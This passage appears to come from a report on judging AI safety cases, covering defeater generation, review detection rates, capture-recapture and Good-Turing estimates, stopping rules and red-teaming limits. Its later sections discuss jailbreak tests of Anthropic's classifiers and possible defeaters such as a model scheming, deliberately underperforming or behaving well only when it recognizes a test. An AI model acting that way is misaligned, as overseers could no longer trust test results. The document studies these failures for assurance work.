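Language models can produce objections much faster than people can. In January 2024, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* described using a model to generate defeaters for cases written as eliminative arguments. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested the older GPT-3.5 on two real-world cases without giving it any worked examples. The model identified some defeaters, but the paper presents the results as preliminary and the model as an aid to human analysts. A year later, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* still judged such tools promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgment. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), researchers had used language models to write safety cases and find defeaters, but nobody had tried to automate the review itself.

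The quality of generated objections is hard to judge. Rohlinger and colleagues reanalyzed 171 objections, called defeaters, that a language model had written for a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues. The defeaters concern two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified a specific flaw, a specific place in the argument and a good reason.

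One defeater was that the CERN case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. In the analysis, it scores full marks for the flaw and the place but only 1 for the reason, because it was based only on the possibility that the monitor might fail. The same objection to the AI developer's monitoring claim would be much weaker than one based on the history of long-hidden attacks, which gives a reason to expect failure.

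The experts liked most of the reasons but disagreed about which ones were good. For the cruise control, one expert gave full marks to 55 of 75 reasons and the other to 50. They gave the same score to only 42, slightly fewer than the 43 or so that chance would produce. Their agreement can be expressed as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of scores on which they agreed and *p<sub>e</sub>* the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Over both cases and all three questions, the values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

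An objection could get full marks on both scores and still be unsound. Full marks mean that it is specific and reasonable, and a model can describe a nonexistent fault in a specific and reasonable way. The scores therefore don't show how many of the 171 were false alarms. They also don't show what share of the real faults the model found, because researchers would need a list of the real faults to measure that.

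Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the experts' scores, and it achieved an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.84 out of 1. They trained it on the defeaters the experts agreed about, which are probably the easier ones. The software measures relevance partly by how closely a defeater's language resembles that of the safety case. A filter that rewarded this resemblance would tend to discard objections about subjects the case never mentions, and these may be the most valuable objections.

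All these defeaters came from models that are more than two years old. Current models may do much better, but someone would still need to check their objections. Suppose a model writes 200 objections for a few dollars, one in twenty is sound, and an engineer needs half an hour to check each. Checking them all takes 100 hours, or ten hours for every sound objection. If a reviewer enters all 200 in the software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, each one blocks approval until someone deals with it.

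Language models make objections easy to state but help much less with answering them. An objection in a file that nobody has read has hardly been raised, but it may well be foreseeable, because a developer could have run the model and read the file with reasonable effort. As models improve, developers will therefore have fewer excuses for missing an objection, provided that the hours spent reading are counted as part of that effort.

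A developer could also abuse the method by generating 200 easy objections, having the same model answer them and reporting 200|200. *Defeater Cards* partly protects against this by recording how severe each defeater would be if it were true, so a reviewer can see whether the list contains anything serious. It also records the assumptions behind each judgment, so people can reconsider a defeater when circumstances change.

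Language models might help reviewers decide what to check first, but an early attempt was discouraging. Barrett and colleagues gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini the roles of different experts and had them estimate the probability that each of eight known defeaters would survive investigation. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, too close together to rank those defeaters with much confidence. The eighth defeater, that models scheme to get around the developer's tests, was estimated at 19%. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but copies of one model probably share many mistakes. Barrett and colleagues recommend also considering how much damage a defeater would do to the case and how much work it would take to resolve.

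### Felt unease

People sometimes sense that something is wrong with an argument before they can say what. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has the decision-maker formally record any such unease about a safety case, which prompts a search for ways the case may look coherent only because its authors suppressed something. The paper suggests asking whether they left out awkward facts, glossed over the views of dissenting experts or drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. According to the paper, these questions are more pressing now that AI can write polished safety cases that no one involved really understands.

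Suppose an executive feels uneasy about the seven-day argument because its figures are so round. She asks where the five days for updating the safety case came from, and learns that the company has never revised one in less than three weeks. Her unease has led to a specific objection that the developer must answer. If she had learned that the company had met the deadline in several realistic drills, she could have recorded the matter as resolved.

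Unease is difficult to handle when people have looked for its cause and found none. Under the paper's rule it becomes a defeater, but calling it that doesn't specify the objection. Like other unspecified objections, it should affect the executive's confidence rather than block approval. How much it should lower her confidence depends on whether her earlier hunches were right, so a company would need to keep a record of them.

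The paper's trials used an invented company and a published argument about AI risk, and did not establish whether its tests of a decision-maker's understanding work in practice. The method may also fail where it is most needed, because people get used to systems that have not yet harmed anyone. Asking those responsible for the Nimrod whether they felt uneasy would probably have revealed very little.

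## Estimating how many objections remain and when to stop

When a search finds no serious fault in a safety case, either the case has none or the search missed it. To judge which is more likely, assessors need some idea of how good the search was. They also need a way to decide when further searching is no longer worth the effort.

### What it means when a review finds nothing

Suppose assessors think, before a review, that there is a 0.3 probability of a decisive objection, meaning one that would reverse the approval. The reviewers then find none. How much this should reassure the assessors depends on the review's *detection probability*, the chance that it would have found a decisive objection if one existed.

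Let *e* be the initial probability and *d* the detection probability. Reviewers find nothing if no decisive objection exists, which has probability 1 − *e*, or if one exists and they miss it, which has probability *e*(1 − *d*). By Bayes' rule, the probability that one exists after all is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)}$$

If *d* is 0.6, this is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.7), or about 0.15. The table gives the result for three kinds of review, using invented inputs.

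| Detection probability | Probability of a decisive objection after the review finds none |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (a quick read) | 0.29 |
| 0.6 (a competent review) | 0.15 |
| 0.9 (an excellent review) | 0.04 |

Assessors learn almost nothing from a quick read. A developer that reports only that "reviewers found no serious problems" has therefore left out the figure assessors most need.

A second review helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If another team with a detection probability of 0.6 works independently and also finds nothing, the probability that an objection remains falls from 0.15 to 0.06. If the second team has exactly the same blind spots as the first, that probability stays at 0.15.

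Unconceived objections limit what any number of reviews can achieve. Suppose the initial 0.3 consists of 0.2 for a foreseeable objection and 0.1 for one that nobody available could think of. A review that would find nine in ten foreseeable objections then has only a 0.6 chance of detecting an objection if one exists. If it finds nothing, the total falls to 0.15, rather than the 0.04 it would reach if every objection were foreseeable. A review that caught every foreseeable objection would still leave the total at 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

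Engineers have tried to measure detection probability by planting faults. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the idea to a software engineer named Mills, who added artificial defects to a program before testing and counted how many the testers found. Someone could do the same with a copy of a safety case, for instance by changing a test report to describe an earlier version of the model. If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted faults, their detection probability is roughly 0.6. However, Briand and colleagues cite a criticism that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, so 0.6 is probably too high. The method also can't measure how well reviewers find unconceived objections, since nobody can plant an objection that no one has thought of.

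### Estimating the total from two reviewers' lists

Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of all the deer. The method also works with two reviewers who read a document separately.

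Suppose one reviewer lists 12 objections to a safety case and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's objections. If she finds half of all objections, her 10 imply a total of 20. In general, if the reviewers list *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> objections and share *m*, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

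Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different objections, so about 4 remain. Because the lists are so short, a small change in the overlap changes this estimate a lot. About 7 would remain if they had shared 5 objections, and about 2 if they had shared 7. Whoever compares the lists must also decide whether "monitoring may miss quiet attacks" and "earlier attacks stayed hidden for weeks" count as the same objection.

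The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every objection is equally easy to find. Shared training makes reviewers notice the same things, which breaks the first assumption. If this raised the overlap from 6 to 8, the estimated total would fall to 15. The reviewers would have found 14 of those, so they would appear to have almost finished.

Unequal difficulty has a similar effect even when the reviewers are independent. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy objections and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer lists 18 objections, and 13 appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 25, when there are 40. Unconceived objections are the extreme case, because neither reviewer can find them, so they add nothing to the estimate.

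The estimate can also be far too high. If a security expert reads only the monitoring section and a lawyer reads only the shutdown plan, they will have few objections in common even if both are thorough. Dividing the work this way is a sensible way to find objections, but the small overlap then gives a poor estimate of how many remain.

Briand and colleagues compared several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects, using professional programmers at NASA as inspectors. One document, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, contained 29 defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. With four or more, Briand and colleagues recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. For some of the documents, the "known" defects were those found later in development, so the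 true totals may have been higher.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also found that the method's assumptions do not fully hold for software, so it underestimates the remaining faults. The paper proposed correcting the estimate with a factor drawn from experience, which frontier AI developers mostly lack. Even in software, the evidence comes mainly from researchers testing the method, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that the field still needed experience of using it in practice.

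For a safety case, a high estimate of how many objections remain is more useful than a low one. If the estimate from two reviewers with similar backgrounds is still high, the search should probably continue, but an estimate of zero may only mean that they think alike.

### Findings that turn up only once

A decision-maker sometimes needs to know how likely people are to encounter a remaining fault, rather than how many faults remain. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

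Suppose testers have collected 200 reports of an AI system failing, and the reports describe 40 kinds of failure, 10 of which appear only once. The estimated probability that the next report describes a new kind is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{10}{200} = 5\%$$

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of reports. To see why this works, take one of the 200 reports at random and pretend that it hasn't arrived yet. It would be new if no other report described the same kind of failure, which is true of 10 reports in 200.

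Applying the formula to reviewers' objections would give misleading results, because a reviewer normally writes down each objection once, however often she thinks of it. If one reviewer lists 12 objections, each appears once, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the next will be new, even if she has found them all. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same point about bug lists with one entry per bug, and say that their method needs records of how often users actually encounter each bug.

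The estimate suits automated testing better. In *fuzzing*, a program generates huge numbers of partly random inputs and feeds them to the software under test. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this as a search for new species, where a species might be an input's path through the code. In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on an image-handling library and generated 973 million inputs. It found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and no crashes. It had found an estimated 97.7% of the paths after one day, so six more days added only two percentage points.

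Testing that finds no crashes may have missed some, but it still lets us bound the chance that the next input exposes an error. If no error has appeared so far, an input that exposes one must do something no earlier input did. The chance of an error is therefore no greater than the chance of seeing something new, which the Good-Turing method estimates. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the estimate for this purpose.

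The bound applies only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate. *STADS* compares the fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If the fuzzer never generates very large files, its week of testing provides no evidence about a fault that only very large files trigger.

A second problem is that good testers learn as they work. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this *adaptive bias*. A fuzzer's chance of finding a given error rises as it learns where to look. In one of the *STADS* runs, the estimate made at ten minutes was that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the code's statements by fifteen minutes, but it covered 83.3%. People who review safety cases learn too. Someone who finds a faulty assumption about monitoring will probably look for related ones, so reviewers who raise few objections on the first day may still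 raise many on the second.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use reports from users, whose behavior matters more to a release decision than a fuzzer's. They call the Good-Turing figure a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. That is true on average, but the figure is often too low in a particular sample, so a developer can't treat it as a guarantee. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples.

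A genuine guarantee needs far more data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error of the Good-Turing estimate is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence and 22 observations, this allows an error of more than 1, which is useless because probabilities run from 0 to 1. Getting the error below 0.1 takes about 2,600 observations, and below 0.01 more than 250,000. An automated test of an AI system might produce that many observations, but a panel of reviewers will not.

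### Checking the results as they come in

Testers usually check their results as they go and stop when the results are good. This undermines ordinary statistical guarantees, which apply to a single check at a time chosen in advance, because each extra check is another chance to stop on a lucky result.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem for AI systems by treating the test as a series of bets. A simplified version of their method works as follows:

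1. The developer chooses a tolerance, say a 10% chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure.
2. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true chance is below 10%.
3. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1.
4. Testing stops when the gambler has $20.

If the true chance is 10% or more, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however often anyone checks. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the true chance has fallen below 10%. Reaching it takes 32 sessions in a row without a new failure, and a single new failure loses 90% of the money. The full method spreads the money over many starting times and bet sizes, so that failures early in testing do less damage.

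Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, which they sorted into 538 kinds of failure. With a 10% tolerance, it needed an average of 3,045 sessions before it could stop. An automated judge with occasional human checks reduced the number of sessions people had to label to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

These large numbers of sessions provide only modest assurance. A 10% tolerance still allows almost one session in ten to show a new kind of failure, and the method counts a deleted database the same as a badly named file unless the developer sets up the categories differently. The method also requires the tests to resemble real use, or to differ from it in a known way. Attackers who change their methods after release would violate that condition.

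### Adding up the doubts on the list

Another approach is to assign a probability to each part of a safety case and combine the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues did this for the seven-day argument, counting seven components: how strongly the evidence supports each of the three timing claims, three side-claims about that evidence, and the side-claim that the steps follow without delay.

The *sum of doubts* method adds the probabilities that each component is wrong. For the seven components to give 95% confidence overall, the doubts can total no more than 5%, so each can be at most

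$$\frac{1 - 0.95}{7} \approx 0.7\%$$

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives almost the same answer, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues think reaching 99.3% for any of the claims would be extremely difficult, and the fragment is only a small part of the full safety case. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 components would need 99.95% for each.

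Barrett and colleagues give an illustration with more ordinary figures, between 60% and 90% confidence in each component. Multiplying these gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts add up to more than 1, so the other method gives zero. Multiplication assumes that the components are independent, which is doubtful when the same team and budget support all three steps. Adding the doubts doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

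The sum covers only doubts that somebody has listed, so forgetting one makes a case look better. If the developer never thought of the side-claim about delays, the remaining six doubts of 0.7% each would give almost 96% confidence instead of 95%. To correct this, an assessor has to add a doubt for missed objections. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer missed something decisive, the guaranteed minimum falls from 95% to 90%. This extra doubt is larger than any listed doubt and harder to support with evidence.

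Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such totals are more useful for comparing versions of a case than for deciding whether to trust one. If adding a second, independent way to shut down the model raises the total from 17% to 30%, the increase is informative even if neither figure is believable.

### Deciding which listed doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues obtained estimates for eight known defeaters by running a *Delphi* exercise with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini. In a Delphi exercise, experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough, and the final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less. The highest estimate was 73%, for the objection that attackers may have data that undermines the developer's tests,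 and the estimate for scheming was 19%.

To test the method, Barrett and colleagues first gave the copies 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended. The copies' answers were better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated just by staying near the average, and the copies gave less extreme probabilities than people. The questions also had definite answers, whereas nobody has established whether the eight defeaters are sound.

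Agreement between the copies is even weaker evidence, because they saw one another's answers. The training data ended in October 2023, so the estimate for scheming could not reflect anything researchers learned later.

Barrett and colleagues use such estimates to decide which defeater to investigate first. They consider four factors:

- whether the defeater threatens the logic of the argument;
- how likely investigators are to sustain it;
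- how much confidence in the case would rise if they refuted it;
- how much work the investigation would take.

Barrett and colleagues put defeaters that threaten the logic first, followed by those that would force large changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest by adding the probability to the gain in confidence and dividing by the effort. The objection about long-hidden attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38, so it comes before the objection that executives may ignore the shutdown protocol, which scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85.

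Adding the probability to the gain is a mistake, because it lets a very likely but trivial defeater outrank a serious one. A defeater with a probability of 0.9, a gain of 0.001 and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank above the hidden attacks. Barrett and colleagues let developers weight the factors and advise them to test how much the weights matter. Multiplying the probability by the gain, then dividing by the effort, would be simpler than weighting. The hidden attacks would then score 0.1, the shutdown objection 0.024 and the trivial defeater 0.0015.

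### What trouble-free operation adds

However carefully people review a safety case, they may still miss something. A system that has worked for a long time without failing provides a different kind of evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right objection. Rushby combines the two kinds of evidence in a formula that he credits to Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo:

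$$p_{srv}(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})(1 - p_{F|f})^n$$

Here *p<sub>srv</sub>*(*n*) is the probability that the system survives *n* demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to work, such as a flight. The term *p<sub>nf</sub>* is the probability that the system has no faults, which the safety case is used to estimate. The term *p<sub>F|f</sub>* is the probability that the system fails on a given demand if it has a fault.

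Suppose a safety case justifies 90% confidence that there is no fault, and a faulty system would fail once in 1,000 demands. The probability of surviving 1,000 demands is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.937$$

As the number of demands grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same, so the probability never falls below 0.9.

Now suppose the system has already completed 3,000 demands without failing. A faulty system would have had only about a 5% chance of doing so. Bayes' rule raises the probability that there is no fault from 0.9 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 0.995. If a poorer review had justified a starting probability of only 0.8, the same record would raise it to about 0.988. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to less than one, so the operating record makes up for most of what the poorer review may have missed.

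This works only if faults show up fairly often. If a faulty system fails once in a million demands, 3,000 demands without a failure raise the probability of no fault (*p<sub>nf</sub>*) from 0.9 to only 0.9003. Nobody knows how often a faulty system would fail, so Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the worst case. Rushby reports that if *p<sub>nf</sub>* is above 0.9, the chance of surviving *n* demands stays well above the minimum as long as the system has already completed more than a tenth of that number. One type of airliner makes between 100 million and a billion flights over its lifetime, so manufacturers build up this record gradually, from test flights to regular service.

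Rushby thinks that the analysis applies, with suitable adjustments, to systems in general, even autonomous ones. But it assumes that a faulty system has the same chance of failing on every demand, which is doubtful for AI models. Developers replace them every few months, and a new version may have faults that the old one lacked. Customers find new uses for them. Attackers look for weaknesses and share what works, so a model might handle a million requests without failing and then fail a thousand times in a day after someone publishes an attack that works.

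An operating record is also only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. If novel attacks can stay hidden for weeks, some of the 3,000 "successes" may have been unnoticed failures. And when a single failure could kill thousands of people, a developer can't responsibly wait for one to learn how often failures occur.

### When another round of search is worth its cost

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses indefeasibility as the "stopping criterion" for both developing and evaluating a safety case. This criterion leaves out how much effort the search takes and how much harm a missed objection could do. Comparing the benefit of one more round of search with the effort it takes gives a rule that includes both.

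Let *q* be the probability that a decisive objection exists and nobody has found it, *d* the chance that another round would find it if it exists, *H* the harm that finding it would avert, and *C* the cost of the round, including delay. Another round is worthwhile if

$$q \times d \times H > C$$

Suppose *q* starts at 0.3, each round independently has a detection probability of 0.6, a missed objection would cause $100 million of harm, and each round costs $2 million. The table shows what happens as successive rounds find nothing.

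| Rounds that found nothing | Probability that a decisive objection remains | Expected harm averted by another round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $18 million |
| 1 | 14.6% | $8.8 million |
| 2 | 6.4% | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 2.7% | $1.6 million |
| 4 | 1.1% | $0.65 million |

The developer should stop after the third round, because a fourth would cost $2 million and avert only $1.6 million of expected harm. The estimate of harm must cover everyone, not just the developer, or the developer will stop too early. The cost of delay should likewise include the benefits users miss while they wait. For example, patients may die if a model that helps doctors is delayed.

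The rule determines when to stop a particular search, not whether the system is safe enough. Suppose only the first reviewers are available for a second round, and they have a 5% chance of finding what they missed. The round would avert only about $0.7 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth its $2 million cost. But the probability of a decisive objection is still 14.6%, which may be far too high for approval. If so, the developer should hire different reviewers, change the system or give up on the release.

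British health and safety law uses a stricter test. Employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which engineers usually call keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer must show the disproportion, and must compare cost and risk before any accident happens.

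Applying the duty to searches for objections means multiplying the expected harm by some factor greater than 1. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, the developer in the table would have to pay for a fourth round, since three times $1.6 million is more than $2 million. If it meant ten times, the developer would have to pay for six rounds in total. The law sets no single figure. British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce them, so a system can be unacceptable even if the developer shows that further search isn't worthwhile.

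Both tests are easier to apply to a factory than to frontier AI, where *q*, *d* and *H* are all partly guesses. The guesses matter most when the possible harm is enormous. If *H* is $100 billion, the simple rule requires 11 rounds in the example above, but those rounds would hardly be independent. Reviewers would run out of new ideas long before the eleventh, and each further round would find less than calculated.

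Once excellent reviews have dealt with every foreseeable objection, money may do more good elsewhere. Suppose there is still a 12.5% chance of a decisive objection that nobody available could think of, and the possible harm is $100 million. Another $2 million round of the same search would avert none of that harm. If spending the $2 million on restricting access to the model would halve the harm, whatever its cause, it would avert about $6 million of expected harm even if nobody identified the objection.

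## What red-teaming of AI models can and cannot rule out

Developers also look for faults in the model itself, and AI safety cases often rely on the results. Testers try and fail to make the model produce a certain harm, and the developer concludes that the harm will not occur after release. That conclusion also depends on further premises, each with its own defeater.

| Premise | Example of a defeater |
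|---|---|
| The testers tried hard enough | Users will make far more attempts than the testers did |
| They were as skilled as real attackers | Someone outside the group knows a method that none of them knew |
| They had as much access as attackers will have | Customers can retrain the model, and the testers could not |
| The test resembled real use | The released product gives the model tools that it lacked in the test |
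| The model performed as well as it could | It underperformed deliberately |
| The model acts the same way outside tests | It behaved well because it recognized a test |
| The grader recognized every success | The grader rejected an answer that was in fact harmful |

A grading error undermines the test report itself, while the other defeaters undercut the inference from the report to safety after release.

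The kind of safety argument determines which premises matter most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) mentions inability, control and alignment arguments. Deliberate underperformance mainly threatens inability arguments. A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model, so it depends heavily on the testers' effort and skill. An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, so it fails if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

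### What happened when more people tried

Anthropic has repeatedly tested its *classifiers*, which screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. Its testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private test and a week-long public demo, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes tests of a successor in 2026.

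| | Private test | Public demo | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 | Not stated |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | Over 1,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The figure of 4,720 hours comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which gives a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the demo, so Anthropic would have reported no successes if the demo had ended then. Four people got through on the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a strategy that Anthropic considered borderline.

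The larger number of participants may not be the only reason the demo found what the private test had missed, because the questions were also different and Anthropic had revised the system to refuse fewer harmless requests. The two participant counts also use different criteria. The private test's count includes only people who had made at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times, while the demo's includes only people who had passed at least one question. Counting everyone who tried the demo gives 13,960 participants.

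Testers found no universal jailbreak in 2026, but a few thousand hours without one is weak evidence that the successor is harder to break than the system in the demo. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time, and a test of 1,700 hours would find none about 63% of the time. These percentages are rough, because the rate is based on a single success and testers learn as they go. Anthropic has somewhat better evidence in the number of attempts, since testers made 198,000 and found only one high-risk vulnerability.

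The definition of success also matters. Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against a model without classifiers, and 86% succeeded. With classifiers, 4.4% succeeded, or about 440 prompts. A system can therefore resist every universal jailbreak that testers try and still give hundreds of harmful answers. This may be acceptable if an attacker needs detailed answers to many questions, but not if one answer is enough. In the tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer just below that mark counted as a failure, though an attacker might still find it useful.

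Graders make mistakes as well. The demo's automated grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader. That error rate is low for most purposes, but a single misgraded answer can reverse a conclusion that depends on there being no successes.

The demo was in some ways easier to attack than a system in real use. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have responded to attacks as it noticed them. But real attackers have more than a week and no reason to report what they find.

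### Forecasting rare behavior from a small sample

Even a large group of testers makes far fewer requests than a model's users will. Suppose each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 requests would find nothing 99.9% of the time, but a million requests after release would have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge this gap. They rely on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that failed once might still succeed occasionally. They call the chance that a request produces the behavior in question its *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

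1. Collect a sample of requests like those the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular harmful one.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
4. Fit a curve to show how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, and extend it to the number expected after release.

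Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. The curve has the form

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants estimated from the ten riskiest requests. Jones and colleagues chose this form because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect it. Many of their measurements also fit it.

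In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 works once in 100 million tries (10<sup>−8</sup>), and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 should work once in 100 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in ten. Testers who tried 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, but a release that received 100,000 requests would probably get one that works about 10% of the time.

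Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest request, which used various sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If these two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average.

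The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is a more dangerous mistake than being too high. A simpler method that assumed a standard bell curve was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

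In a safety case, the forecasting method can partly replace the premise that testers made enough attempts, but it still depends on the premise that the test resembled real use. Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt. They also tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of requests in the sample, whereas popular models receive billions a day. They suggest updating the forecast with real requests during deployment.

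A forecast also doesn't show what a rare failure would look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of rare behaviors. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples answers until the behavior appears and then trains the model on those examples. That baseline takes a lot of sampling when the behavior is very rare.

### Harms that are not on the list

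The classifier tests and the forecasts both start from a harm someone has already defined. Most red-teaming works this way, so it can support a claim about each harm on the developer's list, but not the side-claim that the list is complete.

In *open-ended red-teaming*, by contrast, testers look for risks that nobody has listed. A developer might give them an AI agent for a month and ask them to report anything it does that the company would regret. The results are harder to use because nobody can calculate or forecast a success rate without a definition of success. But this testing can reveal hazards that a safety case omits.

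Stelling and colleagues assessed whether the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, which are their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, commit them to such testing. Amazon scored highest with 10%, which on the study's scale means that its framework barely acknowledges the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how five of the same companies' frameworks dealt with unknown risks as of June 2026, but does not score them on this.

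| Developer | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | Not covered |
| G42 and NVIDIA | 7% | Not covered |
| Anthropic | 0% | Literature reviews, experts, research and monitoring, but no specific measures before release for finding new kinds of risk |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | Will keep assessing whether other kinds of risk may arise |
| Meta | 0% | Analyzes whether new capabilities may pose new risks |
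| OpenAI | 0% | Uses red-teaming and bug bounties to find unknown vulnerabilities |
| xAI | 0% | No explicit process |
| Cohere, Magic, Microsoft and Naver | 0% | Not covered |

OpenAI's entries in the two assessments look inconsistent, since the index describes an April 2025 version of the company's framework, which predates the other assessment. The two assessments may have measured different things. Stelling and colleagues wanted to see a search for new categories of harm, which is different from searching a company's systems for unknown security holes.

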